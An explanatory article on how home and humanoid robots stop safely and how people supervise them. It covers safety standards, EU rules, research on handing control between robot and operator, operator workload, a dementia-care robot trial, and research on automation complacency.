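Robots also fall outside emergencies. IEEE Spectrum's *Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics share their thoughts on falling bots* describes how Agility's humanoid Digit collapsed while stacking boxes at a trade show in 2023. Teleoperation may also cause falls. Popular Science described a video in which Tesla's Optimus falls backward after moving as if taking off a virtual reality headset. Observers suspected that it was copying its remote operator, but Tesla did not respond to a request for comment, so the cause remains unconfirmed. If the observers are right, the robot carried out a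 movement that its safety layer should have blocked.

Makers of humanoids can answer that Evans describes a crude stop. A light body with a soft covering reduces the harm from a fall, and a robot can sit or kneel before its motors switch off, much as Tau's robots lie down in their safety mode. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found growing research interest in compliant mechanisms, which yield on contact, and in control software that handles hardware failures and falls.

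Kneeling is most suitable as a safety response when the robot has some time, such as after a low-battery warning or a lost connection. It takes a second or two, during which the motors, power supply and balance software must all work. People often press an emergency stop because one of these is behaving strangely. If the balance software is at fault, the robot cannot rely on it to kneel safely. A second, independent controller could help, but not if a knee motor has failed. The robot also needs a clear patch of floor, which may be hard to find beside a bed.

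Unlike a biped, a statically stable robot on a level floor can almost always stay in a safe position without doing anything. This depends on more than whether the robot has legs. A robot that balances on two wheels also falls when it loses power, while a four-legged robot that can lock its joints might stay standing. Wheeled robots with a broad base can tip over too, especially on a ramp or with a heavy load at the end of the arm.

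### When stopping is dangerous

Even a wheeled robot can hurt someone by stopping. The right response depends on what the robot is doing, and cutting the power has different effects from keeping the motors on to hold the robot still.

| Situation | If the robot holds still | If the motors lose power | A safer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying hot tea | Tea may spill if it brakes hard | The arm may sink or the gripper may open | Brake gently, then keep the cup level |
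| Helping a person stand up | The person may be stuck halfway | The person may fall | Hold firm, then lower them slowly onto a seat |
| Pressing a hand against a wall | The pressure continues | The pressure may ease, or a brake may lock the arm in place | Back away, or let someone move the arm by hand |
| Holding a fork in a person's mouth | The person may not be able to pull back | The fork may drop | Withdraw along the path it came in |

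When a robot carrying a mug of tea brakes steadily, the slope of the tea's surface equals the deceleration divided by gravity. In a mug 8 centimeters wide, braking at 0.5 meters per second squared raises the tea about 2 millimeters at the front edge. Braking at 3 meters per second squared raises it more than a centimeter, and sloshing can carry it higher, so a robot that brakes hard to avoid a toddler may spill tea on the child. But from 0.6 meters per second, the robot needs 36 centimeters to stop at the gentler rate and only 6 at the harder one.

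It is better to avoid the choice. The robot can drive more slowly whenever it carries something hot, put a lid on the cup, or fill the cup less.

Stopping safely is harder when the robot is helping a person stand, because there may be no position it can safely hold for long. Holding still gives the person something to lean on, but someone with weak legs cannot stay half-standing until a remote operator reconnects. To lower them safely, the robot must locate the chair and respond to the person's weight. So a robot that relies on an operator for every ordinary movement may still need an autonomous routine for its most dangerous moments. A manufacturer could reasonably decide not to let a directly teleoperated robot support people at all.

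The Machinery Regulation allows for such responses. It lets an emergency stop trigger protective movements where necessary, and it doesn't require an emergency stop device on machines where one would not lessen the risk. It also defines a normal stop, after which the machine cuts power to the motors concerned, and an operational stop, in which the motors stay powered while the machine monitors that it remains still. An arm holding a cup or a standing humanoid may need an operational stop.

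### Standards for home robots

Safety standards turn these principles into tests. Manufacturers generally follow the standards voluntarily unless a law or a customer requires them to. ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the most relevant standard for home robots, and its current edition dates from 2014. A final draft of its replacement is in the approval phase, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that the replacement was still unpublished.

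An earlier draft of the revision (ISO, 2024) covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots for personal and professional services. It has separate clauses on stopping, braking, speed, force and physical contact with people. Other clauses address wireless controls, one control device for several robots, and several control devices for one robot. The draft distinguishes autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual modes, so it allows for robots whose operator changes during the day.

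The draft relies on a separate standard for how fast parts of the human body approach a machine. A designer would use these speeds to set a keep-out distance. A footnote warns that such figures may not suit elderly people and children, who may be the people who spend the most time near a home robot.

ISO 13482 covers most home mobile manipulators, but its 2024 draft excludes toys, medical devices, and cleaning robots that have their own standards. Stretch could therefore fall under different rules depending on whether Hello Robot sells it as a household helper or as a medical device for people with paralysis. In North America, a separate safety standard, UL 3300, covers service, education and entertainment robots, including consumer products.

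ISO is also drafting a standard for actively balanced robots, ISO 25785-1, but it won't cover humanoids in homes. The committee draft applies only to industrial environments that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, so it would exclude a directly teleoperated humanoid in a living room on both grounds. For household robots, it refers readers to ISO 13482. ISO 25785-1 had no announced publication date in September either, according to Le Fil Robotique.

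A manufacturer can still follow the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and make its own assessment of the risk of falling. But ISO has not published a standard specifically for two-legged robots that buyers could use to judge whether a humanoid's kneeling routine is reliable enough for a bedroom.

### European rules on remote supervision

The EU's Machinery Regulation goes further than most rules in defining what a remote supervisor may do. It will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions.

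For mobile machines that work autonomously, the regulation provides for a "supervisory function" where relevant, which lets a person check on the machine from a distance without watching it all the time. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. They must be able to see its working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine must alert them to dangerous situations that need their attention. The machine must not operate when this function is inactive.

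A remote worker who takes over an arm to grasp a cup does more than this, so the regulation would probably treat that worker as a driver, which includes people who guide a machine by remote control. A driver must be able to see well enough to operate the machine safely, with additional devices if direct vision is poor. Controls that can cause dangerous movements generally have to return to neutral when the driver lets go. A spring-loaded joystick does this, but the blending described earlier could keep the gripper moving after the joystick returns to neutral.

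The regulation also requires the machine's own control system to perform the safety functions during autonomous work, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. A company therefore cannot comply by hiring more attentive operators.

If a robot's behavior changes as it learns, the regulation requires its designers to keep it within a defined task and movement space. Learning must not change safety settings in dangerous ways. These limits are easier to apply to a robot that only folds laundry than to one that owners can teach any chore. Robots that learn must also record their software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. The record could help establish why a robot hit someone, but it is only for showing the authorities that the robot complies, so it doesn't give an injured resident a right to see it.

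It is less clear whether these rules apply to home robots. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi may well be radio equipment, but it is debatable whether a mobile manipulator is a household appliance. A manufacturer could compare it to a robot vacuum cleaner, while a regulator could object that few appliances have an arm that can reach someone's face. The exclusion is harder to invoke for a robot designed for commercial cleaners or care homes. Le Fil Robotique points out that the applicable rules depend on how people use a robot, not on its appearance.

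The regulation also exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. This exemption may cover a Stretch in a university robotics lab, but a long trial in someone's home is much harder to describe as laboratory use.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it does not yet apply to home robots and may never apply directly to many of them. It therefore does not guarantee that a person can intervene when a home robot's software makes a mistake.

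In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery, including Article 14. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardization, notes that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* stresses that the Machinery Regulation's existing safety rules still apply in full to AI until the new requirements take effect.

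Article 14 of the AI Act could apply directly from August 2028 to a home robot that is excluded from the Machinery Regulation as a household appliance, if its AI counts as high-risk. This is because the Omnibus did not move radio equipment or medical devices out of the AI Act in the way it moved machinery.

That depends partly on whether the AI is a safety component. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that functions which only assist users or improve performance will not automatically qualify. But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. Grasping software could meet it even if the manufacturer says the software exists only for convenience, because a failure could make the robot drop a kettle.

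## Supervised autonomy: the robot acts and a person approves, watches or takes over

Under supervised autonomy, the robot does the task by itself, so a large part of the operator's job is noticing when it needs correcting. Rules about human oversight rely on someone doing this. The designer can have the operator approve each action in advance, watch and veto, or wait until the robot requests help.

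### Approval, veto and help on request

The robot can propose each action and wait for a person to approve it. If clearing a table takes 40 actions and each approval takes 4 seconds, the person spends 2 minutes and 40 seconds approving actions.

When the person has a veto, the robot goes ahead unless they stop it. Suppose the gripper is 30 centimeters from a vase that the software has mistaken for a cup, and is moving toward it at 10 centimeters per second. The person has three seconds to stop it, which is enough for someone who is watching but not for someone in the next room. The robot no longer has to wait for approval, but the person can't do much else while it works.

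With help on request, the robot works unwatched and calls a person when it gets stuck. This frees most of the person's time, but it only works if the robot can detect when it needs help.

| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Demand on the person | How a mistake gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The robot waits | A decision for every action | The person approves a bad action |
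| Monitoring with a veto | The robot goes ahead | Constant attention | The person notices too late |
| Help on request | The robot waits, if it has asked | Occasional interruptions | The robot doesn't ask |

One robot can use all of these. It might fold towels unwatched but ask for approval before picking up a wine glass.

### When the person decides to take over

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, worked out a handover rule for software that was learning to drive a car. A person watches, takes over when they judge that the car is in an unsafe situation, and keeps full control until they hand it back:

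u = g · u_human + (1 − g) · u_AI

This resembles the formula for blending, but g is always 0 or 1, so the person and the software never steer at the same time. The researchers wanted people to have uninterrupted control because frequent switching can feel to drivers like a delay in the car's response, and they then steer differently.

Kelly and colleagues trained the software on the corrections and tested it on a road with stationary cars to weave around. In a real car with simulated obstacles, it had no collisions and never left the road. Software trained only on ordinary demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers caution that they had too little data from the real car to draw firm conclusions.

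They also recorded how unsure the software was each time the person took over, and set a threshold by averaging the values from the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the car collided about 12 times as often per meter when it started above this threshold as when it started below it. A record of takeovers can therefore help a designer decide when a robot should ask for help.

The rule fails when the person sees the danger too late. Kelly and colleagues consider their method unsuitable where people can't quickly recognize and react to unsafe situations. A person supervising a robot that folds laundry has plenty of time to react, but a glass that the arm knocks off a kitchen counter hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

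### When the robot decides to ask

A robot that asks for help spares the person from watching. In *ThriftyDAgger*, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), it asks when either of two estimates passes a threshold:

ask for help if novelty > δ or risk > β

The researchers estimate novelty by training several copies of the software on different samples of the demonstrations and measuring how much their outputs differ. If the copies would all move the gripper toward a mug in nearly the same way but toward a teapot in very different ways, then probably the mug is a familiar situation and the teapot a new one.

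Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish the task from where it is, with that chance discounted for slow progress. The software needs this second estimate because a familiar situation can still be difficult. Hoque and colleagues give the example of moving a utensil close to a person's mouth, which requires precision no matter how often the robot has done it.

The robot takes control back only when its proposed movement is close to what the person is doing and the risk has fallen well below the level that triggered the request. If the robot took control back at that same level, control could switch back and forth whenever the risk hovered near it.

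In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The researchers compared the full rule with versions that used only one of the estimates, and with Kelly and colleagues' rule.

| What triggers a handover | Successes alone | Successes with help available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
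| A person who is watching | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The two versions with one estimate performed equally well without help, so the difference between 18 and 12 successes probably comes mostly from when they asked for help, although with 20 attempts each, chance may have played a part. The risk-only robot failed eight times even though a person was ready to help. Its risk estimate was based on familiar situations and could be badly wrong in unfamiliar ones, so the full rule uses risk only when novelty is low.

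The full rule also worked on a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs. The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. The robots asked for help when they needed it and completed an average of 9.2 tasks. When the participants instead watched all three robots without playing the game and decided when to step in, the robots completed an average of only 5.1 tasks. The participants also stepped in more often, 10.6 times instead of 7.9. Watching several robots at once was apparently so hard that people did worse even without the game to distract them.

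The thresholds depend on how much help the person is willing to give. With a budget of 1%, the software sets each threshold so that about 1% of past moments would have exceeded it. The budget keeps interruptions manageable, but it reflects the operator's availability rather than the harm a mistake could do. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators may be available. A robot helping someone to the bathroom at 3 a.m. would then take some risks without asking for help, even though it would have asked at noon.

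### Asking which option is right

A robot may also need help because an instruction is ambiguous. If someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, choosing the metal one could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduces a method called KnowNo for such cases. A language model lists up to four possible next steps, plus the option "not listed here", and gives each a confidence score. The robot acts if only one option passes a threshold, and otherwise asks the person to choose.

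The method sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past examples to limit how often the right answer gets left out. The researchers collect 400 example situations and label the correct option in each. For every example they calculate a score:

score = 1 − confidence in the correct option

Suppose the robot is allowed to fail in at most 15% of situations. In the basic version of the method, the researchers sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 341st, because 85% of 401, rounded up, is 341. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8, or 20%.

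If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 30%, both options pass the threshold and the robot asks. If it gives them 75% and 10%, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking. The threshold compensates for a poorly calibrated model. GPT-3.5 tended to favor some answer letters over others, but KnowNo still reached its target success rate by asking more often.

In one experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. The target was 75% success, and the robot achieved 74% over 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. A resident who had to answer questions that often would not gain much free time. However, the researchers had deliberately withheld some of the preferences, and a current language model would probably need less help than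 the 2023 models they used.

The guarantee also covers only the choice of option, so the robot can choose the right bowl and still drop it. It assumes that the list of objects is correct, so it doesn't help if the camera software has labeled the metal bowl as plastic. It also assumes that the person answers correctly and that new situations resemble the examples. Even when these assumptions hold, the 15% is an average over all situations, so a robot that is wrong about every metal bowl could still meet it by being right about every towel.

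### The robot that is confident and wrong

A robot that decides when to ask for help won't ask before a mistake if the situation looks normal by the measure it uses. For example, all copies of its software can agree on the same bad grasp, or a language model can give a wrong option 95% confidence. If a robot would get 20 of 1,000 actions wrong without help and recognizes 90% of those mistakes in advance, it asks for help with 18 and makes the other two without warning.

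A robot makes fewer requests when it learns to do more, but also when it becomes overconfident, so a drop in requests doesn't prove that it has improved. Because the robot works more minutes without a human decision in both cases, measurements of drift toward autonomy need to include an independent count of mistakes.

If the person can also interrupt, they can catch some of the mistakes that the robot misses. In a method Chernova and Veloso proposed in 2009, the robot requests help when its confidence is low, and the person can also correct it at any time. The person still has to be watching at the right moment, and people tend to pay less attention when a robot rarely needs help. If nobody notices a mistake, the safety layer is the last protection.

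### How many robots one operator can look after

If robots ask for help only now and then, one operator can look after several. Their number is called the fan-out, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), estimate it as

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = 1 + NT / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work well while the operator ignores it, and interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. If NT is 9 minutes and IT is 1 minute, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can handle, is 10. The operator spends a minute with each robot in turn and gets back to the first one just as it needs help again.

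Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) uses a slightly different formula, AT / IT, where the activity time AT is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command. The two formulas agree if the robot also works during the intervention. If it stops for the intervention, AT is 9 minutes and the result is 9, because one of the ten robots is always standing still while the operator helps it.

To test their formula, Olsen and Wood had people race to search mazes with 18 simulated robots and measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at once. Fan-out was 1.46 for robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.11 for robots that planned a path around nearby obstacles. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the planning robots reached 9.09. A robot could likewise seem more capable in a home with clear floors than it would in a cluttered one.

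Slowing the robots down also raised the fan-out. The simplest robot had a fan-out of 2.54 at the lowest speed but only 0.89 at three times that speed, which means the operator couldn't keep even one robot busy. A company could raise the fan-out of a home robot by making it fold more slowly, even though the robot would be no more autonomous and would finish less laundry per hour.

In practice, the formula tends to overestimate fan-out. People often stepped in before a robot got stuck because they could see a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot, so neglect time was shorter than the robot's abilities allowed. Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has to decide which one to help and work out what it was doing. If this adds 30 seconds to a one-minute intervention, the fan-out falls from 10 to 7. The interface also affects fan-out. When Olsen and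 Wood reduced the screen resolution so that people had to scroll, the fan-out of the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97.

### When several robots need help at once

Robots don't take turns asking for help. Suppose each of ten robots needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least two need it at the same moment is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 · 0.1 · 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

The 26% assumes that every robot gets help immediately. With a single operator, some robots have to wait, and others join the queue behind them. A standard queueing model can estimate the delay. It keeps the averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute but lets individual times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. A robot then waits about two minutes on average for the operator, and an average of only about 7.5 of the ten robots are working. With five robots, the average wait falls to about half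 a minute, but the operator is idle more than half the time.

That idle time is useful. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in simulations that operators who share a group of robots may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. But a company that pays its operators by the hour has a reason to assign them as many robots as the formula allows, which makes residents wait longer. A two-minute wait matters far more to someone who is halfway out of a chair than to someone whose shirt is half folded, so a fleet that does both kinds of work needs to handle urgent requests first.

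Requests with a shared cause are harder to plan for. A faulty software update or an internet outage can stop every robot at once, much as a power outage in San Francisco left many of Waymo's robotaxis waiting for remote help. Suppose each robot still needs help 10% of the time, but half of that time is due to events that affect all ten robots. The probability that two or more need help at once falls to about 14%, because the requests are bunched together, but the probability that all ten do rises from one in ten billion to about 5%. One more operator would barely help then, so each robot has to be able to wait safely by itself.

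### Laundry with a specialist on call

Remote help lets Weave Robotics sell a robot that can't yet handle every garment. Its first home robot, Isaac 0, stays in one place and folds a load of laundry in 30 to 90 minutes, according to New Atlas. When it meets a difficult garment or makes a mistake it can't fix, a Weave specialist takes over for 5 to 10 seconds. eWeek's *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* adds that the specialists can see through cameras on the robot's head and wrists.

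Short corrections like these work well for folding clothes because the shirt stays on the table while the specialist looks at it, and moving a sleeve once may be enough for the software to continue. The specialist doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the home.

Fan-out depends on how often the robot needs correcting as well as how long each correction takes. If Isaac 0 works for five minutes between 10-second corrections, the formula gives a fan-out of 31. If the specialist also needs 20 seconds to connect and work out what has gone wrong, the fan-out falls to 11, and with only one minute between corrections it falls to 3. If specialists have to watch the robot to notice its mistakes, the fan-out is close to 1 however short the corrections are.

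The wheeled Isaac 1 gives remote operators a harder job. Popa reports that it also makes beds, picks up dirty clothes, and puts away shoes and toys. An operator who takes over in a bedroom may first have to work out where the robot is, what it is holding and whether anyone is nearby. Interventions could therefore take longer than with Isaac 0, even if its software is better than Isaac 0's.

Sunday reports that its laundry robot Memo needed no teleoperation for 99.8% of its task time. If nobody had to watch the robot between interventions, one operator could handle 500 of them (a fan-out of 500). By contrast, Tau's cleaning robots need one operator each for most of their work. These figures cover different chores and different degrees of help, so they provide little evidence of how many robots in homes with children a company could safely assign to one operator.

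### When the person served cannot supervise

A queue of remote specialists works for laundry because they can see whether a shirt is folded. Supervising a robot that looks after a person is harder. A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire runs a trial in which a Stretch 4 robot called Robbie helps Brian Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian is 59 and has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. His wife, Brenda, cares for him and uses a motorized wheelchair.

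*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Robbie, a robot that rolls into Brian and Brenda's living room several times a day. It reminds Brian to eat lunch, drink water and take his medicine, and prompts him to wash after he enters the bathroom. Before an exercise video, it asks whether he wants to exercise and waits for a yes or no. The couple keep the list of prompts on their wall. Brenda used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave Brian alone for long. Now she goes out to shop or play mahjong, and says Robbie will take care of him.

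This looks like approval before each action, and it gives Brian a real choice about exercise. But his yes shows only that he is willing, and the prompt may still be wrong. If the robot reminded him to take pills he had already taken, he might be unable to catch the mistake. If he says no to a reminder to eat, he may not be hungry, or he may have forgotten that he skipped breakfast. A robot that always accepts his answer may let him go without food, while one that keeps asking overrides a decision he may be able to make himself.

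The usual safe response, to stop and wait, also fails here. It does no harm when a robot is doing laundry, but a robot that stops giving reminders may cause a missed dose. If it delivered 98% of six reminders a day, it would still miss three or four a month, and Brian might not notice any of them.

An earlier robot for people with dementia relied on a human teleoperator to judge when the person needed help, according to *Assist-As-Needed* (2025). The New Hampshire researchers automate that judgment with sensors and rules. In one household Downs describes in *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, the robot took standing at the microwave for a set number of seconds as a sign of confusion, drove over and played an instructional video. The video did no harm if the person was just waiting for soup.

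Medicine leaves less room for error. *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People* (University of New Hampshire, 2021) describes a planned system with a sensor near the pill bottle. If the sensor detected no movement, the robot would remind the person, and after a few unanswered reminders it would alert a remote caregiver. This is help on request, and the request goes to someone who can judge the situation. But the sensor detects only movement near the bottle, so if Brian picked it up and put it down without taking a pill, such a system could treat the medicine as taken and alert nobody.

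Families seem to understand this limit. In *Does assistive technology contribute to safety among home-dwelling older adults?*, a woman whose mother had an electronic medicine dispenser still wanted someone to visit and check that her mother had taken the pills. Caregivers in *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging* trusted a home robot with selected tasks or for limited periods, but didn't expect it to take over responsibility for care. Brenda's trips to the store fit that description, provided she can be reached and get home in time.

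Prompts also become less useful as dementia progresses. In *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia*, caregivers said they had to be there to repeat the tablet's prompts and direct the person's attention to the tablet. One said that at her mother's stage a prompt "becomes just noise". Unlike a tablet, a robot can come closer and repeat itself, but its prompts may eventually become less useful too.

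Someone also has to maintain the robot. *Co-STAR* (2026) describes an autonomous therapy robot that stayed for a week in nine homes of people with dementia. Six households completed at least the recommended two sessions, and the main obstacle was often a technical fault rather than a lack of motivation. The New Hampshire team began a pilot with five families before its work with Robbie became public. In *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, Sanborn (2025) quotes a researcher who called the robots "fully autonomous". However, graduate students maintained the prototype, and Downs lists the lack of round-the-clock technical support as a limitation.

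So when Brenda is out, nobody may be supervising Robbie continuously. She and the researchers control it mostly beforehand, by deciding which prompts it gives and when. That can be reasonable for a robot that mainly talks and plays videos, but there must be a way to detect when an expected report is missing. For example, the robot could message Brenda after every completed reminder, and a separate service could call her if a message failed to arrive. She would then get the call even if the robot had lost power or wrongly registered that all was well.

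The same arrangement would be much riskier if Robbie also handed Brian his pills or held a cup to his mouth. A Stretch 4 with a gripper can hold out a bottle while someone drinks from it through a straw. Someone who has trouble swallowing may need help within seconds, so a caregiver at the store can't supervise that task, even with a good alarm.

People with dementia can still supervise some of what a robot does. One man in the pilot had welcomed a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive because he already knew what to do. Sanborn describes how the researchers try to make such decisions with participants. A yes-or-no button can't show whether a man no longer needs a reminder or no longer understands why he needs it, so someone who knows him has to keep asking.

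## When human supervision stops working

In an emergency, a supervisor who lacks even one thing needed to intervene may be no more useful than no supervisor. When Brenda is at the store, for example, she knows what Robbie is supposed to do and has the authority to stop it, but she can't prevent an accident in the living room because she can't see the room and couldn't get home in time.

### What a supervisor needs

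Suppose a robot is carrying a pan of hot soup to the table by itself when a toddler runs into the kitchen. To prevent a burn, the supervisor needs six things at the same moment.

| What the supervisor needs | How it can go missing |
|---|---|
| Sight of the hazard | The toddler is behind the robot, or the supervisor is in another room |
| Understanding of what the robot will do | The supervisor expects the robot to stop, but its cameras haven't detected the child |
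| Time | The robot reaches the toddler before a remote worker can connect |
| Authority | A babysitter sees the danger, but only the parents' phones can control the robot |
| Practiced skill | The supervisor last steered the arm months ago and tips the pan |
| Spare capacity | The supervisor is busy with another robot |

If a supervisor has each of these six 95% of the time, and the gaps occur independently, they have all six only about 74% of the time. In practice the gaps often coincide, because a tired person looks less carefully and reacts more slowly.

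Adding more people helps only if those who notice a danger can alert someone able to stop the robot. A resident in bed may see a toddler near the robot but be unable to press a button, while a remote worker who could stop the robot is looking at the table through its camera.

### The ironies of automation

Operators of industrial plants faced similar problems long before home robots existed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can make the problems with its human operators worse. Her argument rests on three premises:

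1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including faults that nobody foresaw.
2. Dealing with such a fault takes practiced skill and an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing.
3. People gain both by controlling the plant, which is the work that automation takes away from them.

Automation therefore leaves operators with the hardest work and less preparation for it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new target level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects back and forth. An operator who has only watched for a long time may lose this skill, and will usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

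Operators also need time to build a picture of the plant. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A kitchen is simpler than a plant, but a remote worker who connects to a stalled robot may not know that the pan on the counter has just come off the stove.

The argument applies to some home robots much more than others. A specialist who helps robots with difficult garments all day gets plenty of practice, while a resident whose robot gets stuck twice a year is much less prepared. Bainbridge acknowledged that frequent alarms keep operators experienced, and concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

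### Scheduled practice

One of Bainbridge's remedies is to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or to train them on a simulator if that is impractical. For a remote worker, ten minutes of direct teleoperation would be about 2% of an eight-hour shift. The company would have to choose chores in which a clumsy movement does little harm, such as moving towels, but those aren't the chores in which skill matters most. Workers could practice riskier chores, such as moving a pan of hot soup, on a simulator, but it can't include faults that its designers haven't thought of.

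General practice with a robot doesn't replace practice with particular objects. Samuel Kunz was already well practiced with his four-legged robot, but Scheidemann and colleagues still gave him a little time with the objects before most of the tasks in his home, though not before he fetched a snack and a drink. A remote worker who visits dozens of homes a week would rarely be able to practice with the objects first.

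### Watching and alerts

Practice also doesn't keep people attentive. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A company that pays someone to watch one reliable robot all afternoon can count on close attention for only a small part of that time.

She therefore argued that an automatic alarm has to do this monitoring. But an alarm helps only if it leaves the person enough time to respond. Suppose a remote worker needs 5 seconds to connect, 8 to understand the scene and 2 to act. In those 15 seconds, a robot moving at 0.3 meters per second travels 4.5 meters, far enough to cross most kitchens. To alert the worker early enough, software would have to predict a toddler's arrival 15 seconds ahead. It can give that much warning of a low battery or a blocked hallway, but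 hardly of a running child, so the robot must stop before it asks for help.

Earlier alerts also tend to cause more false alarms, because the software has less evidence to go on. Suppose one in 1,000 actions is dangerous, and the software raises an alarm for 95% of dangerous actions and 2% of safe ones. It will raise about 20 false alarms for every real one. A person who has checked 20 false alarms may dismiss the next alarm without looking.

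Someone also has to notice when the alarm fails, so Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" where necessary. The separate service that could call Brenda about a missing report would be such an alarm. Having operators keep a log is a weaker remedy, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Good control software can make a developing fault harder to see. If a wet glass starts to slip, the software may keep tightening the gripper, so the glass looks steady on camera until it breaks. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor unusual changes and fail obviously. A robot could follow this advice by reporting, before the glass slips or breaks, that it is using twice the normal grip force.

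### The automation conundrum

Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with automated systems, gave a related argument the name "automation conundrum" in 2017. It can be set out in three premises:

1. People trust a reliable system and pay less attention to it.
2. Someone who only watches takes in less than someone who acts, and may also get less feedback from the system.
3. Taking over successfully depends on knowing what is happening at that moment.

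As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less able to take over. Daily practice would weaken the argument in *Ironies of Automation*, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because a skilled operator can still be looking elsewhere.

It doesn't follow that a more reliable robot is more dangerous overall. The number of mistakes that get past the supervisor is

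uncaught mistakes = mistakes · (1 − share caught)

Suppose a robot makes 20 dangerous mistakes in 10,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 90% of them, so 2 get through. An update then halves the mistakes to 10, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 70%. Now 3 get through, so the robot does more harm even though it makes fewer mistakes. If the update had cut the mistakes to 2, the same relaxed supervisor would miss an average of 0.6. Even with no supervisor, only 2 would get through, the same number as before the update.

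A moderate improvement can therefore be riskier than a large one. A company that releases an update needs to measure how well people supervise the new version, since measurements from the old one may no longer apply.

### Experiments on taking over

Endsley had tested part of this argument with Esin Kiris in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives specialized advice, until it failed. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness, and the researchers thought the loss most likely came from the change from active to passive processing. A resident who has just chosen which cup the robot should pick up may therefore be better prepared to step in than one who has only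 watched it.

Researchers call it complacency when people rely too much on automation and monitor it too little. They cite Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, among other works, for the finding that a long run without trouble can produce this over-reliance. Competing tasks can make it worse, which is a particular problem for home robots because people buy them so they can do something else.

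Complacency can be a reasonable choice rather than laziness. If checking an action takes 5 seconds and one action in 1,000 goes wrong, a person spends an average of 83 minutes checking for each mistake. Few residents would do that for laundry. But the habit of not checking becomes dangerous if the robot moves on to handling hot drinks.

A broader test, a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch, combined the results of 18 experiments. The researchers expected more automation to help while it worked and to do more damage to performance when it failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated this ranking with the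 participants' results. A correlation of +1 means that a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

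The averages support the lumberjack effect, but they measure how consistently performance changed, not by how much. Results also varied between experiments. In the 1995 navigation experiment, the degree of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with both awareness and performance after the failure, while another study found that people with more automation did slightly better after a failure.

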